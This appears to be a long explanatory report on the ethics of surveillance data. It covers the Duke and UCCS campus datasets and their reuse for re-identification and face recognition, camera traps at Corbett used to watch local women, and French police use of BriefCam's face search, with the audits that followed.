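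At American universities, an ethics committee called the institutional review board reviews research on human subjects. Duke's board approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data with researchers who asked for it. The team filmed outdoors and posted the data on a website where anyone could download it.

Tomasi's team put up posters at the entrances to the filmed area, describing the research and giving contact details for people who wanted their data erased, but nobody asked for this. According to The Duke Chronicle's *You asked about the Duke data set study*, Tomasi did not mention consent forms, and the newspaper could not obtain a picture of the posters or a list of the people recorded. Such a list may never have existed, because the research didn't need names. Former students who wrote to the newspaper to ask whether they were in the data got no answer.

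### From tracking to re-identification

Other researchers soon used the footage for a narrower task, person re-identification. In *Unlabeled Samples Generated by GAN Improve the Person Re-identification Baseline in vitro*, Zheng, Zheng and Yang (2017) cut the pedestrians out of every 120th frame, or one every two seconds, and kept Duke's labels. The resulting dataset, which became known as DukeMTMC-reID, has 36,411 pictures of 1,812 people.

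Of those people, 1,404 had walked past at least two cameras. Zheng and colleagues trained a network to tell people apart using pictures of half of them, and tested it on the other 702. In each search, the software received a picture of one person and had to find the same person, filmed by a different camera, among 17,661 pictures. A standard network put a correct picture first in 65.2% of searches. Adding computer-generated pictures of pedestrians to the training set raised this to 67.7%.

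Making the derived dataset took little work because Duke had already paid for the filming and labelling. Further versions followed for video clips, groups and personal attributes. Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, also found pictures of the Duke students, from footage recorded by a motion-tracking team, in QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for recognising faces at low resolution. SeeQuestor, a company that sells video software to police forces, partly funded QMUL-SurvFace.

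Harvey traced the users of the data through published research. According to the Chronicle, the investigation found 143 verified citations from China, 47.8% of the worldwide total, and 57 from the United States. Researchers from Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk had tested software on the Duke data or on datasets derived from it. A New York Times article on the surveillance of the Uyghur minority had named all four among companies supplying Chinese police with face recognition. Two Chinese military academies had also used the data. For the United States, Harvey lists work by Microsoft and IBM and work connected with the Department of Homeland Security.

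The papers that cite Duke's dataset, DukeMTMC, are research, and a company that tests a method on the dataset may never sell a product trained on it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), a study of three face and person datasets, found no clear evidence that DukeMTMC was used commercially. But the citations show that laboratories serving police and armies could develop their methods on recordings of students who didn't know about this use. They don't show who else downloaded the data, and Duke says it has no way of knowing.

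### Tomasi's apology

Duke closed the website on 25 April 2019, after press reports prompted its review board to investigate. Tomasi apologised in a letter to The Duke Chronicle, *Video analysis research at Duke*, and took full responsibility for filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections. Tomasi said the board was not to blame because the team had failed to consult it "at critical junctures". Tomasi also defended the research, writing "I have never worked on facial recognition" and describing the work as analysing the motion of objects, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other".

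There is no reason to doubt the statement about faces, but linking a person's tracks from different cameras is re-identification even when the software relies on clothing instead of the face. The 2017 tracking paper, which Harvey attributes to Megvii, used a person re-identification model to link tracks. Zheng and colleagues therefore turned one part of the task Duke had set into a separate test. Harvey also notes that the dataset's creators published a paper in 2017 on tracking social groups across cameras, with surveillance and security among its stated applications. The team may not have foreseen who would use the data, but it could have foreseen that the data might be used for surveillance.

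### A telephoto lens in Colorado Springs

The Colorado photographs covered many more days. Terrance Boult's group pointed a camera with an 800 mm lens out of an office window at a campus path 100 to 150 metres away. Harvey (2021) writes in *UnConstrained College Students Dataset* that the group programmed the camera to start between classes, when it would catch the most faces. Günther, Hu and colleagues (2017) report in *Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge* that it took one picture per second on 20 days between February 2012 and September 2013, and that the pictures contain more than 70,000 faces. According to the Associated Press article *Colorado students photographed for facial recognition study*, they show 1,732 different people.

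Members of the group manually sorted the faces by person. They couldn't assign an identity to about half of the faces, but a fifth of the people they did sort appeared on two or more days. Duke's footage came from a single day, so a program could match students by their coats. But in Colorado the same student might appear in a winter cap one month and sunglasses another, and only the face would link the two pictures.

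Recording on repeated days also captured people's habits. Harvey quotes the group's remark that a student with classes at 12:30 on Mondays and Wednesdays would show up on almost all of those days. Harvey could read the dates and times from data embedded in the image files. Anyone with a named photograph of a student could therefore have searched for that student's face and learned when they usually crossed the lawn.

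Boult's group put up no posters and deliberately kept students unaware of the recording, because Boult wanted people "acting naturally in public", as they do in front of real surveillance cameras. The funders included the Office of Naval Research and the intelligence research agency IARPA. The group released the dataset in 2016 and withdrew it in April 2019.

### Boult's defence

Boult defends the dataset in Biometric Update's *UCCS facial recognition dataset creator says research succeeded and privacy concerns misplaced*. He says that the group took the pictures in public, attached no biographical details and shared them only under a restricted research licence, and that the government paid for the research but never received the data. The university's review board had examined the protocol. Boult also remarked that some of his critics were voicing their concern on Facebook, next to photographs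 of themselves.

The point about the government is reasonable, but Harvey replies that advances in this field come partly from the data, so the funders benefited from the students' pictures without holding copies. Leaving out biographical details protects people much less, since a face can easily be matched to a name. People who post a portrait have chosen the picture and know that it exists, whereas the students in Colorado made no such choice. Biometric Update cites Lata Nott of the Freedom Forum Institute, a US think tank, as saying that the law protects photography in public places as expression but may not protect the training of an algorithm.

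Boult said that he had waited five years before releasing the data, by which time most students would have graduated. But the first photographs date from February 2012, so a release in 2016 came less than five years after even the earliest ones, and students from the 2013 sessions could still have been enrolled. Waiting for students to graduate would have done little to protect them anyway, because leading algorithms can match photographs of the same person taken many years apart.

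### Three recognition challenges

Organisers have run three public competitions on the Colorado pictures. In 2017 the entrants received labelled faces of 1,085 people and had to pick those people out from other passers-by. The best programs recognised about half of the known people's faces when allowed 1,000 false identifications in the whole test. When people were photographed on a different day from their labelled pictures, every program recognised less than 20% of the faces, and less than 3% when allowed only 100 false identifications. Günther and colleagues called recognition across days far from solved. Software has improved greatly since, as the NIST video tests showed.

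The competition also improved the dataset's labels. Günther and colleagues ran three of the entered programs on the faces of students whom human labellers had been unable to identify. When all three programs matched a face to the same known person, the organisers added that label. This added labels to 2,676 more faces in the test set. The organisers manually checked about 100 such labels from a smaller set and found one mistake.

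A second competition followed in 2018. After its withdrawal in 2019, the dataset returned for a third, the University of Zurich's *UCCS Watchlist Challenge*, announced for 2024. By then it held more than 85,000 faces. Entrants received a gallery of 1,000 students with ten pictures each, and about 40% of the students appeared on two or more days. The organisers presented this gallery as a watchlist and gave detecting criminals as an example of its use. But they controlled access more tightly, requiring applicants to link to the web page of a senior person in the field and accept the licence before receiving a password.

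### Why withdrawal failed

Taking DukeMTMC down did little to stop researchers from using it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found at least 135 papers that used the data after the takedown, several of them at the field's leading conferences. At least 116 of these used a derived dataset. One such dataset, DukeMTMC-reID, was still free to download.

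Peng and colleagues measured this more systematically in 2021. They collected papers that cited DukeMTMC or one of its derivatives and read about a fifth of them. The papers they read from 2020, the first full calendar year after withdrawal, used the data 73 times, which means about 365 uses that year if the sample was typical. They call their counts lower bounds because they kept finding derived datasets that were missing from their list. No register of derivatives exists, and when they checked 38 datasets for stable identifiers that would make them traceable, they found none.

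The lack of a clear notice made matters worse. The Duke page returned a network error, with no statement that people should stop using the data, and the apology appeared in a student newspaper. A researcher in another country who found the derived version might not have known that anything was wrong. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) found in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* that the field had no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset.

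*Dynamic Template Initialization for Part-Aware Person Re-ID* (2022) avoids DukeMTMC-reID because of privacy concerns. It also avoids MSMT17, another pedestrian dataset, which had disappeared from its original website for reasons its users did not know. But *SCORE* (2026) trains on a version of MSMT17 and on CUHK03, which shows 1,467 people on the campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The paper argues that its data raise no ethical concerns because they are public and major conferences have accepted them for years.

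Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million face pictures that the company withdrew in the same month, has stayed in use even longer. *How Private is Private?* (2026), which tests methods for protecting privacy by making faces unrecognisable, still uses a dataset derived from it. The paper acknowledges that the people shown did not consent, and says that the licences of its sources permit research use and derivative processing. But Peng and colleagues found that Microsoft's original licence prohibited distributing the dataset or its derivatives. That licence disappeared along with the official website, which makes the mistake easy to repeat.

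### Does the footage improve tracking?

Defenders of these datasets argue that they improve surveillance software. A University of Hamburg study tested that claim on tracking, the task for which Duke made its recordings. Wrobel (2026) summarises the results, which come from a project by Pranav A., in *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets*.

This kind of tracker relies partly on an encoder, a network that turns a picture of a person into a template. The study compared encoders trained on re-identification datasets with a general pretrained encoder, using eight network designs and three sets of pedestrian-tracking footage. The specialised training did not improve tracking. Pooling five of these datasets into one larger training set did not help either, which makes it less likely that the individual datasets were simply too small.

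The study also found a likely reason. After the training, the colour of a person's clothes was far easier to read from the templates than their identity. Different people wearing the same colour were falsely matched three to five times as often as people wearing different colours. A program that wrongly links one in a thousand pairs of strangers in different colours could therefore link three to five in a thousand pairs of pupils in matching school uniforms.

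Duke's footage was filmed in a single day, so each student wore the same coat in every picture. A network learning from it might recognise a student by a red coat, since this would often give the right answer during training.

The study concludes that nobody should build such datasets, because they have no benefit to weigh against the missing consent. The evidence is strong for tracking, where the result held across eight designs, but weaker for other uses. Specialised training might still help police search stored footage for one particular person, which is closer to the test that Zheng and colleagues built. Re-identification datasets are also used to compare programs. The Hamburg researchers needed footage of pedestrians to measure tracking, so their result is a stronger argument against training on such data than against testing on it.

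If a general encoder tracks people just as well, critics of surveillance could not remove that ability by having every campus dataset taken down. In *Emergent AI Surveillance*, Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025) studied software that police can use to find objects, such as a particular bag, in large amounts of footage. Their models could pick out individual people even after training on pictures that contained no people. Two safeguards together cut successful person matching to below 2% and kept 82% of the performance on objects, but the study also found weaknesses in them. The case for consent doesn't depend on these findings, because filming people without asking wrongs them however useful the footage is.

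### What each safeguard would have prevented

Duke's ethics review board set conditions that would have prevented most of the harm if the researchers had followed them. No camera would have filmed the paths outside the chapel, and military academies would have had to ask for the data. A university group such as the one in Sydney would probably still have been given the data, and the dataset it derived could have spread unless the terms forbade passing the pictures on. The board's weakness was that it depended on the researchers to report changes, and it learned of them only from the press, years later.

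Colorado's review board examined the protocol, and the project went ahead using covert photography. The university's spokesman said the study had collected no personal information, which is hard to accept if a recognisable face counts as personal information. Stricter enforcement would have changed nothing, because the problem was what the board considered harmless. Peng and colleagues call review boards an imperfect fit for research on datasets.

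Duke's posters could protect only people who read them, understood what might follow and wrote to the team. Tomasi reported in good faith that nobody had written, but silence from about 2,000 people hurrying between lectures is poor evidence that they agreed. The posters also described research on motion, so even a careful reader could not have objected to uses that nobody had yet thought of. Posters in Colorado would have let some students take another path, but they would also have spoiled the experiment as Boult had designed it.

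Consent in advance would have been better than either, and people can give it without having to pose. *Adversarial Pairwise Reverse Attention for Camera Performance Imbalance in Person Re-identification* (2022) describes an outdoor dataset whose participants consented through a phone app and uploaded a reference picture of themselves. The researchers labelled only these people and discarded the pictures of other pedestrians. Boult's group could have asked students in January to agree to be photographed at unannounced times during the semester. Most would soon have stopped thinking about the camera. The group would have had fewer faces, and it would still have had to remove or mask bystanders before release.

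Duke's licence barred commercial use but not use by armies or police forces. It also allowed people to adapt and share the data, so it permitted the derived datasets. Licence restrictions are generally weak protection. Peng and colleagues found that only three of 21 software repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M repeated its restriction to non-commercial research.

Checking each applicant works better, and the Colorado case offers some evidence for this. Harvey found at least four papers that used that dataset, compared with about 300 verified citations for Duke's. The comparison is rough, because Duke's data suited a more popular task. Boult's restrictions didn't keep everyone out. One of the four papers involved Beihang University, which works for China's military, and Harvey had enough of the pictures to train an image generator on them.

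Taking down a dataset's website stops new downloads from that site, and doing so promptly would have limited the spread. But Zheng and colleagues published their derived re-identification dataset in January 2017, about four months after Duke's release, and the public outcry came more than two years later. To prevent the derived dataset, Duke would have had to notice the breach almost at once.

Researchers can at least tell participants beforehand that nobody can recall copies of a dataset that others have already downloaded. The consent form for *HABIT* (2026), a dataset of people interacting with robots, includes this warning and an address for withdrawal requests. If someone withdraws before release, the team deletes everything that shows them. After release, it removes their recordings from its own sites within fourteen business days and leaves them out of later versions.

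## Wildlife cameras at Corbett Tiger Reserve used to watch local women

The teams at Duke and Colorado Springs photographed people deliberately, but wildlife researchers usually do it by accident. Their main tool is the camera trap, a motion-triggered camera left in the field for months. Its infrared light is almost invisible, so people who walk past may never notice it. At Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India, forest staff use camera traps to count tigers and to find animals that may have attacked someone, but some staff have also used the pictures against local women.

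Trishant Simlai, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge, spent 14 months around the reserve between October 2018 and December 2019 and interviewed about 270 local people. He and his colleagues, including the conservation researcher Chris Sandbrook, published their study in November 2024. Women from nearby villages have a legal right to gather firewood and grass in parts of the forest. They also go there to escape violent homes, and to sing, smoke and talk in ways their villages disapprove of.

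### The photograph from 2017

In 2017 a camera trap on the edge of the reserve photographed a woman relieving herself in a place people used because their village had no toilets. Mongabay India (2023) reports that a forest guard and a couple of temporary forest watchers shared the picture in local WhatsApp and Facebook groups. The woman was autistic and a Dalit, a member of the most marginalised group in India's caste system, while the guard came from a privileged caste. Dawn's *Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India* (2024) quotes a villager on how they retaliated: "We broke and set fire to every camera trap we could find".

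The watchers came from the woman's own village and shared the picture locally, so neighbours could recognise her by sight. The case did not involve face recognition.

Even so, people around Corbett had reason to fear face recognition. Staff who flew drones over marginalised villages sometimes claimed, falsely, that the drones could recognise faces and were linked to people's identity cards. Some staff told Simlai that they aimed to create an "atmosphere of terror". In privileged-caste villages, the same team asked the headman's permission before flying.

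### Quieter songs and longer walks

The women told Simlai that they sing while they work, partly to warn tigers and elephants that people are near. Many fall silent when they see a camera, because they don't know whether it records sound or who will look at the pictures. According to Down To Earth, some avoid the cameras by going deeper into the forest, where thick vegetation makes it easier to run into an elephant. Women who used to tie up their clothes to move freely now keep covered, and the Deccan Herald reports that this leaves less time for collecting.

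A woman told Simlai in 2019 that fear of the cameras was driving her into unfamiliar places. In 2024 a tiger killed her. Her death alone doesn't show that the cameras were to blame, though the danger she described was real.

Many local men liked the cameras because women came home sooner, and some regularly asked to see pictures of their wives. One forest ranger said staff had reported a couple to the police after a camera recorded them in a romantic moment. In *Negotiating The Gaze* (Simlai, 2019), residents describe watchers who claimed to be following them through the cameras and sometimes demanded small bribes or a share of what people had gathered.

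These interviews and observations can show how harm happens, but they don't measure how common it is. Simlai told Mongabay India in 2025 that the press had sensationalised the work and made it sound as if the state had ordered staff to spy on women. The incidents suggest that staff misused equipment under little supervision. Even the lowest-ranking forest staff could open the pictures, and no rules governed how the pictures were used. The forest department tried to discredit the study, alleging that Simlai had broken the terms of a research permit. Simlai replied that the permit covered a separate project on forest staff, and that interviewing villagers outside the reserve required no permission from the department. Rajiv Bhartari, formerly the state's chief wildlife warden, thinks that camera traps at Corbett have done more good than harm.

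### What a face filter would add

Recognizing women by sight depends on local knowledge. A watcher might know every woman in one village and hardly anyone in the next, and an officer newly posted from another district knows nobody. With a face filter, that officer could click on a stranger's face and, without knowing her name, see every other picture in which the software finds her.

The software would also extend the search across years and sites. Camera traps normally stamp each picture with the date and time, and staff know where each camera stands. The results would show which paths a woman used, on which days and with whom, even in years before the officer arrived.

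A husband who wants to check on his wife now has to persuade someone to look through thousands of pictures to find her. A face filter would remove that obstacle.

Conservationists already follow individual tigers across recordings, using software that can tell them apart by their stripes. Researchers estimate how many tigers there are from how often the same ones reappear. Such an archive already has the dates and locations needed to follow people, so nobody would have to install another camera.

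Searches would also often return pictures of the wrong person. If an archive held 10,000 pictures of people, including 20 of one particular woman, a search for her at a false match rate of 0.1% would return about 10 pictures of other people. If the software also found 12 of her 20 pictures, nearly half of the results would show someone else. The real rate could be much higher, given what NIST found about poor pictures and about women and people from South Asia. At ten times the rate, the search would return about 100 wrong pictures along with the 12 right ones.

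Neighbours would notice many of these mistakes, but an outsider might not. Simlai saw a forest officer look at a picture of two men from a marginalised community and judge from their clothes that they were criminals. Staff told the officer that the department had hired the men to dig a canal. People whom officials already suspect would struggle to dispute a false match.

### Human bycatch

Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams (2018), in *Human Bycatch*, use the fishing term for animals caught unintentionally to describe people whom camera traps photograph by accident. They emailed researchers who had published camera-trap studies to ask about their most recent projects, and received 235 replies covering work in 65 countries.

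In 90.1% of the projects, the cameras had photographed at least one person, although 91.9% of respondents had not set out to photograph people. People appeared in under 1% of the pictures in 41.3% of projects, and in at least 10% of the pictures in 22.9% of projects. Of the respondents, 34.1% had pictures of something private, such as a ritual or someone going to the toilet.

Only 26.6% had decided beforehand what to do with pictures of people, and only 8.1% had set out to photograph people at all. Yet 44.3% had used pictures of apparently illegal activity in managing the area. This is function creep on a large scale, in which staff found uses for pictures they already had, and it happened without face recognition.

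About a quarter of the researchers contacted replied, and having troublesome pictures may have made researchers either more or less willing to answer. The survey also left out rangers and other practitioners, who Sandbrook and colleagues think are more likely to photograph people deliberately. It could not measure the harm to the people in the pictures, because it covered only those who ran the cameras.

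### Why it is hard to ask people who walk past

Camera trap operators can't get signed consent before filming, as researchers in a classroom study can, because they don't know who will come along the path and nobody is there to ask. Researchers often hide their cameras from thieves, and a sign beside each one would give away its position. A sign also offers little choice to someone who needs firewood and can refuse only by walking somewhere more dangerous.

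Community agreement looks like the practical alternative. Researchers explain the project at a village meeting, and the village accepts or rejects it as a whole. This can work well. In a village near Corbett's northern boundary where residents had fully agreed to the cameras, a young woman told Simlai that she sings and dances in front of one, hoping that somebody in the city of Dehradun will watch. When villagers elsewhere feared that cameras on the mountains could see into their homes, teams studying snow leopards calmed them by showing them the pictures.

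But the people who attend a village meeting may not be the people the cameras photograph. Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues note in *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data* (2021) that few women attend most village consultations on conservation in northern India. At Corbett, many men approved of the cameras because they kept women at home, so a mostly male meeting might well have agreed to them. Researchers would need to speak to the women separately, and ask the village again before using the pictures in any new way, such as searching them by face.

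Mordecai Ogada, a Kenyan ecologist, thinks researchers should keep camera traps off community-owned land entirely. Ogada calls consent cosmetic, because nobody would agree to strangers putting cameras around their home. The village on the northern boundary is a single counterexample. Ogada's objection is stronger where a village depends on the forest department and can't safely refuse.

Complaining afterwards is hard too, because Simlai says that forest department officials would first ask a woman from a marginalised village what she was doing in the forest. Some people damage the cameras instead. In the 2018 survey, 76.1% of respondents reported interference with at least one camera. The motive they suggested most often was worry about what might happen to the pictures, and theft for resale was another common explanation. Projects that had told local people about the cameras had about as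 much interference as others. Information alone doesn't seem to create trust, although explaining may still help, since some teams may have started doing so only after losing cameras.

### Codes of conduct and deletion

*Conservation and people*, by Sharma, Fiechter and colleagues, sets out one of the two main codes researchers have written, a 2020 code for camera traps that draws on their snow leopard work. They recommend stating the purpose in advance, telling communities about the cameras, blurring faces and explaining any legal duty to report crimes. They also warn against exaggerating what the equipment can do, which the drone staff at Corbett did.

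This code has two weaknesses. It requires a community's written permission only on land the community controls. On government land, researchers need only inform people, so the women at Corbett would have had no say. The code also lets researchers define their purpose broadly to leave room for later questions. Questions about people that fall outside that purpose need additional approval, but a purpose as vague as "forest management" might be stretched to include following people.

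Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues cover drones, social media and other tools as well as cameras. They recommend surveillance only when a less intrusive method won't work and the expected benefit justifies the intrusion, with a new assessment whenever someone wants to use the equipment for another purpose. They propose contact details on the cameras and signs at the entrances to an area that don't give each camera's exact position. They also say researchers should not routinely give governments data about people, which helps when a charity or university runs the cameras, but at Corbett the government's own staff had the pictures.

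Rules on camera placement could have prevented the 2017 photograph if staff had asked villagers which places they used as toilets and kept cameras away from those places. But people go most often to the edges of the forest, where a reserve also needs to detect tigers approaching villages.

Deleting images of people protects them wherever the camera is placed. Some respondents to the 2018 survey already did this. One used a database that doesn't save images of people, and another cited Parks Canada's protocols for deleting them immediately after classification. Simlai suggests having software blur people before staff see the picture, and a later section examines this approach for research video. Deletion protects people more than blurring does because it leaves nothing for a face filter to search. Its main drawback is that it destroys evidence of poaching.

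The journal *Oryx* has added both codes to its ethical standards for authors. This gives researchers a reason to follow them, but the standards don't apply to forest guards who have access to the cameras' memory cards.

### Keeping the pictures on site

Storing pictures locally seems likely to reduce the danger. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes Trap Tracker RT, which receives pictures from camera traps and recognises the animals on a computer owned by the field organisation. It replaces a service that sent every picture to servers in the United Kingdom. In tests it sent an alert about six seconds after an upload finished, and five organisations in Britain and Kenya use it.

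Fergus stresses that owning the computer doesn't by itself keep images on site. The cameras must also upload directly to it, and the alerts must go out through a local mail server. If the cameras send their pictures through a commercial email account, the email company handles every one. Keeping images on site prevents personal data from crossing borders, which the laws of Kenya, South Africa and Uganda restrict, and makes it harder for outsiders to learn where rare animals are.

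The program Trap Tracker RT would not have protected the woman at Corbett, because the men who shared her picture were local staff. When it detects a person, it can email the original picture to everyone on the project's list. It also keeps the originals on the local computer. Its web interface accepts connections only from that computer but has no login, so anyone at the keyboard in a shared ranger office could browse the archive. The program doesn't recognise human faces, but anyone who can copy the stored pictures could run a face filter on them offline.

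Central hosting could add some protection. Under the old service's rules, the host could not share pictures without the partner's permission, and people were blurred or removed, depending on the organisation. Those rules may not have covered the partner's own copies, but they involved a second organisation in handling the pictures, whereas with local hosting one organisation makes all the decisions.

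Fergus accepts that moving the software on site determines where the data go but not what people do with them, and warns that a resident gathering firewood may equally trigger an alert meant to catch poachers. Fergus responds that local control gives these decisions to the organisation accountable to the area. At Corbett, that organisation was the forest department. A local system would also need a login, a record of who opened which picture, and automatic deletion of pictures of people. Fergus plans an option to send alerts as short texts without pictures, which would leave fewer copies on phones.

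### Catching poachers

The best argument for photographing people in forests is that some of them are poachers. Similipal Tiger Reserve in the Indian state of Odisha uses TrailGuard, a camera that recognises people and animals on the device and sends a picture within about 40 seconds. The Better India reports 96 arrests of poachers and 86 seized firearms within ten months, and an estimated 80% fall in poaching. In one case, forest officers identified suspects after camera alerts, obtained a warrant and found three handmade guns and several bows and arrows in their homes (*AI Cameras Help Nab Four Poachers In Similipal Sanctuary*, Odisha Today, 2025).

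These results are impressive, although not everyone arrested was necessarily guilty, and other measures, such as extra patrols, could explain part of the fall. The alerts also go to WhatsApp groups, which is how staff at Corbett spread the 2017 photograph. Testimonies published by the University of Arizona describe villagers at Similipal who were harassed into leaving, and others who remain in what they call an "open jail". The testimonies don't show that the cameras caused any of this, but people in that position have little protection if someone misuses a picture of them.

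Koustubh Sharma, lead author of the 2020 code, does not object to using camera traps against poachers, provided people are warned, as they are with CCTV. A warning sign may keep poachers away, but it may also send them to a valley without cameras. A reserve's decision to post signs depends on whether it mainly wants to deter poachers or arrest them. Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues accept that law enforcement may sometimes need to watch people without their knowledge, if the authorities first establish that this is lawful and legitimate.

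Warnings matter because people who did nothing wrong can suffer the consequences. In Kyrgyzstan, researchers had to give the authorities a picture of an armed man in an area closed to hunting, and the whole community lost its annual conservation bonus. Sharma later wondered whether anyone had properly explained this risk.

An alert about an armed intruder is useful within minutes and doesn't require a face filter or years of stored pictures. Investigators might still want to search an archive to see whether a suspect had visited before. The officers at Similipal needed a warrant to search homes, and a reserve could also require one to search its pictures by face.

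## BriefCam in the French police: a face search that arrived with a software update

French police received a face search function in an update to BriefCam, video software they had bought for other reasons. Canon has owned the Israeli company behind BriefCam since 2018. French law barred investigators from using the new function, but it was switched on by default, and at least one team used it.

### What BriefCam does

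BriefCam detects everything that moves in a video and records when it appeared. Its Video Synopsis display then plays movements from different times together, so a cyclist who passed at 9 a.m. might appear alongside a van that passed at 4 p.m. An investigator can see several hours of movement in a few minutes.

Filters narrow the results by clothing, bag, hat or mask, by vehicle type and colour, or by speed and direction. Each result is a timestamped thumbnail, and clicking it opens the original footage at that moment.

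*Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), the report of three inspectorates that the Interior Ministry sent to look into the affair, describes a search by clothing rather than by face. The footage of a violent assault involving a scooter was too distant to identify the attacker, but it showed a two-coloured T-shirt with an unusual design. Over the following days, investigators seized hundreds of hours of the town's recordings and used BriefCam to search them for similar clothes. Nearly ten days after the assault, they found someone in an identical T-shirt, which led to an arrest.

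The ministry buys such software mainly because of the amount of footage to review. After Mohamed Merah's terrorist attacks in 2012, one investigator needed a year and a half to watch 10,000 hours of video. After the riots of June 2023, the gendarmerie, the military force that polices much of rural France, collected about 26,000 hours of footage from a single municipality.

BriefCam's maker sells three products. Review searches stored footage, Respond raises live alerts, and Research produces statistics. The national police and the gendarmerie bought only Review.

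### Eight years without a legal status

Police in Seine-et-Marne, near Paris, discovered BriefCam at a security trade fair, and its French distributor lent them a copy to test in 2015. An officer in Haute-Garonne found it the same way and persuaded local superiors to buy it in 2017. The police eventually spent about €700,000 on 32 licences without any national plan. The gendarmerie bought the software centrally, paying €587,000 in December 2017 to equip 37 units.

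Neither force checked the software's legal status before buying it. French criminal procedure has a category for programs that help investigators connect pieces of evidence, *logiciels de rapprochement judiciaire*. A magistrate must authorise their use in each case, and investigators must mention it in the case file. Before the first use, the ministry must send a declaration of compliance to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The ministry's lawyers placed video analysis in this category only in January 2023, and the police filed their declaration for BriefCam that December.

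Until then, officers had put the original clips in the case file without recording that BriefCam had found them. Duthe and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will challenge these cases in court, because the files do not mention the software. A defence lawyer who doesn't know that a program chose the clips cannot ask whether it missed one that would have helped the client.

Duthe and colleagues believe that investigators acted in good faith and thought of BriefCam as a kind of super video recorder. But at least one official knew there was a problem. In a late 2020 email published by the investigative newsroom Disclose, the official noted that nobody had declared BriefCam to the CNIL and concluded that "it seems preferable not to talk about it".

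### The update

BriefCam's publisher added face recognition in 2018 without drawing users' attention to it. Duthe and colleagues place the change in the November version, but according to the release notes it came in the April version. An investigator could load up to 500 photographs, and BriefCam would compute a template from each and compare it with the faces in the footage. The program rated each result from one to three stars, with three for high confidence.

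BriefCam already had a search for similar appearance, the one that found the T-shirt. The inspectors treat that search as non-biometric because it compares image pixels and doesn't compute a face template. The distinction matters because French law allows the police to process biometric data that single out an individual only when this is absolutely necessary, and only if a law or regulation authorises it or one of two narrow exceptions applies. None of these authorised face recognition in BriefCam.

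The new face search function was on by default, and only someone with administrator rights could turn it off. By early 2024, 29 licences included it, 43% of the total. Poor budgeting may have kept more officers from using face search than any rule did, because many of the other licences ran older versions for which nobody had bought updates, and some computers lacked the graphics card the function needed.

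On 6 February 2023, police headquarters emailed the services that had BriefCam to forbid them from matching faces with any software. The gendarmerie did not send its units a similar reminder.

### One search, or active use

Disclose's *The French National Police is unlawfully using an Israeli facial recognition software* made the affair public on 14 November 2023. A source in the national police told Disclose that officers were using the face function with no checks and no judicial request. The source said any officer in a service that had BriefCam could request a search by sending in a video or photograph. The internal emails Disclose obtained show that officials knew about the undeclared software and that one senior officer counted its handling of faces among its advantages, but they do not show anyone running a face search.

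The services reported 563 uses of BriefCam to the ministry's inspectors, who call that figure a minimum. The police reported 177 uses for 2015 to 2023, while the gendarmerie's 386 came from 2022 and 2023 alone. Only one of the 563 involved face recognition.

The search took place during the investigation of the riots in the summer of 2023. Investigators loaded photographs of suspects into BriefCam, some of them from the police's criminal records database, and the software found several of these people in street footage. Further enquiries cleared them, and nobody was arrested. The inspectors accept that the search was illegal. They also cite it as evidence that human judgement still decides, because the software could show only that someone had been in the street, not what they had done there. This is true, but the police had still unlawfully searched the movements of people who, as far as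 anyone could establish, had done nothing wrong.

The gendarmerie's criminal intelligence service reported this search to the CNIL but played it down, saying that it worked more like a search for similar appearance and could even use a picture of someone's back. The CNIL's president rejected this account in *Décision n° MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) because a document from the ministry's own file seemed to confirm that the function searched by face.

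The CNIL's public summary, *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo* (2024), describes this use as apparently isolated. The regulator found no live face recognition and no live analysis of street footage for police operations. But it held that the ministry had broken the law, both through the search itself and, more generally, by leaving the function available to officers. It gave the ministry two months to remove or restrict the function and to file the missing declarations and impact assessments.

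Disclose's claim that face search was "actively used" rests on one unnamed source, and widespread use seems unlikely when so few licences had the function. The inspectors add that serious offenders often cover their faces and that night footage is poor. But the figure of one search depends on officers volunteering that they had broken the law, and many relied on memory, so it is safest to read that figure as a minimum too.

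### The Normandy audit

Local authorities had also bought BriefCam. On 22 November 2023 the administrative court in Caen ordered Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of municipalities in Normandy, to delete the data it had gathered with the software. The case then went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled a month later. Before that ruling, the group hired the consultancy CNPP to find out whether anyone had used the face function.

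CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique*, from December 2023, is the only examination in the affair that searched a BriefCam installation for traces of face recognition and published the details. The authority had bought BriefCam in 2016, and a later update added the face function. When the auditor arrived, the function was off, with its menus gone from the screen and its three background services stopped.

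The auditor then searched the event log, which keeps entries for 365 days. On 28 February 2023, an IT department account created a face watchlist, the list of faces to look for, and deleted it eight seconds later. No other face watchlist appeared in the log, and the folder for face pictures was empty. CNPP concluded that the authority had not actively used face recognition during that year.

Eight seconds fits a test or a mistaken click better than a real search. But the entry suggests that the function was still available in February 2023, and the audit does not establish when the authority switched it off. CNPP also found the database passwords in the server's logs, so someone who knew where to look could have altered the record, although the ordinary administrator's screen had no option for this.

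### What the inspections could detect

The Normandy log casts doubt on one of the inspectors' central claims. Duthe and colleagues say they could not check for face searches by computer because, according to the publisher, BriefCam's log does not record which functions people use. But CNPP, working on a later version, found an entry in the Normandy log reading "Face watch list created", with the account and the time.

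Some police computers ran other versions, whose logs may have recorded less. Copying the logs in November 2023 might still have revealed the face watchlists from the previous twelve months, including those from the summer riots. BriefCam had already erased the entries from the four years before that.

The gendarmerie suspended BriefCam three days after Disclose's article, citing legal uncertainty, and removed it from its criminal intelligence service's equipment in March 2024. The CNIL therefore had nothing to examine when it visited that service on 21 May 2024.

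| Who looked | Evidence | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Internal emails and a police source | How often officers searched by face |
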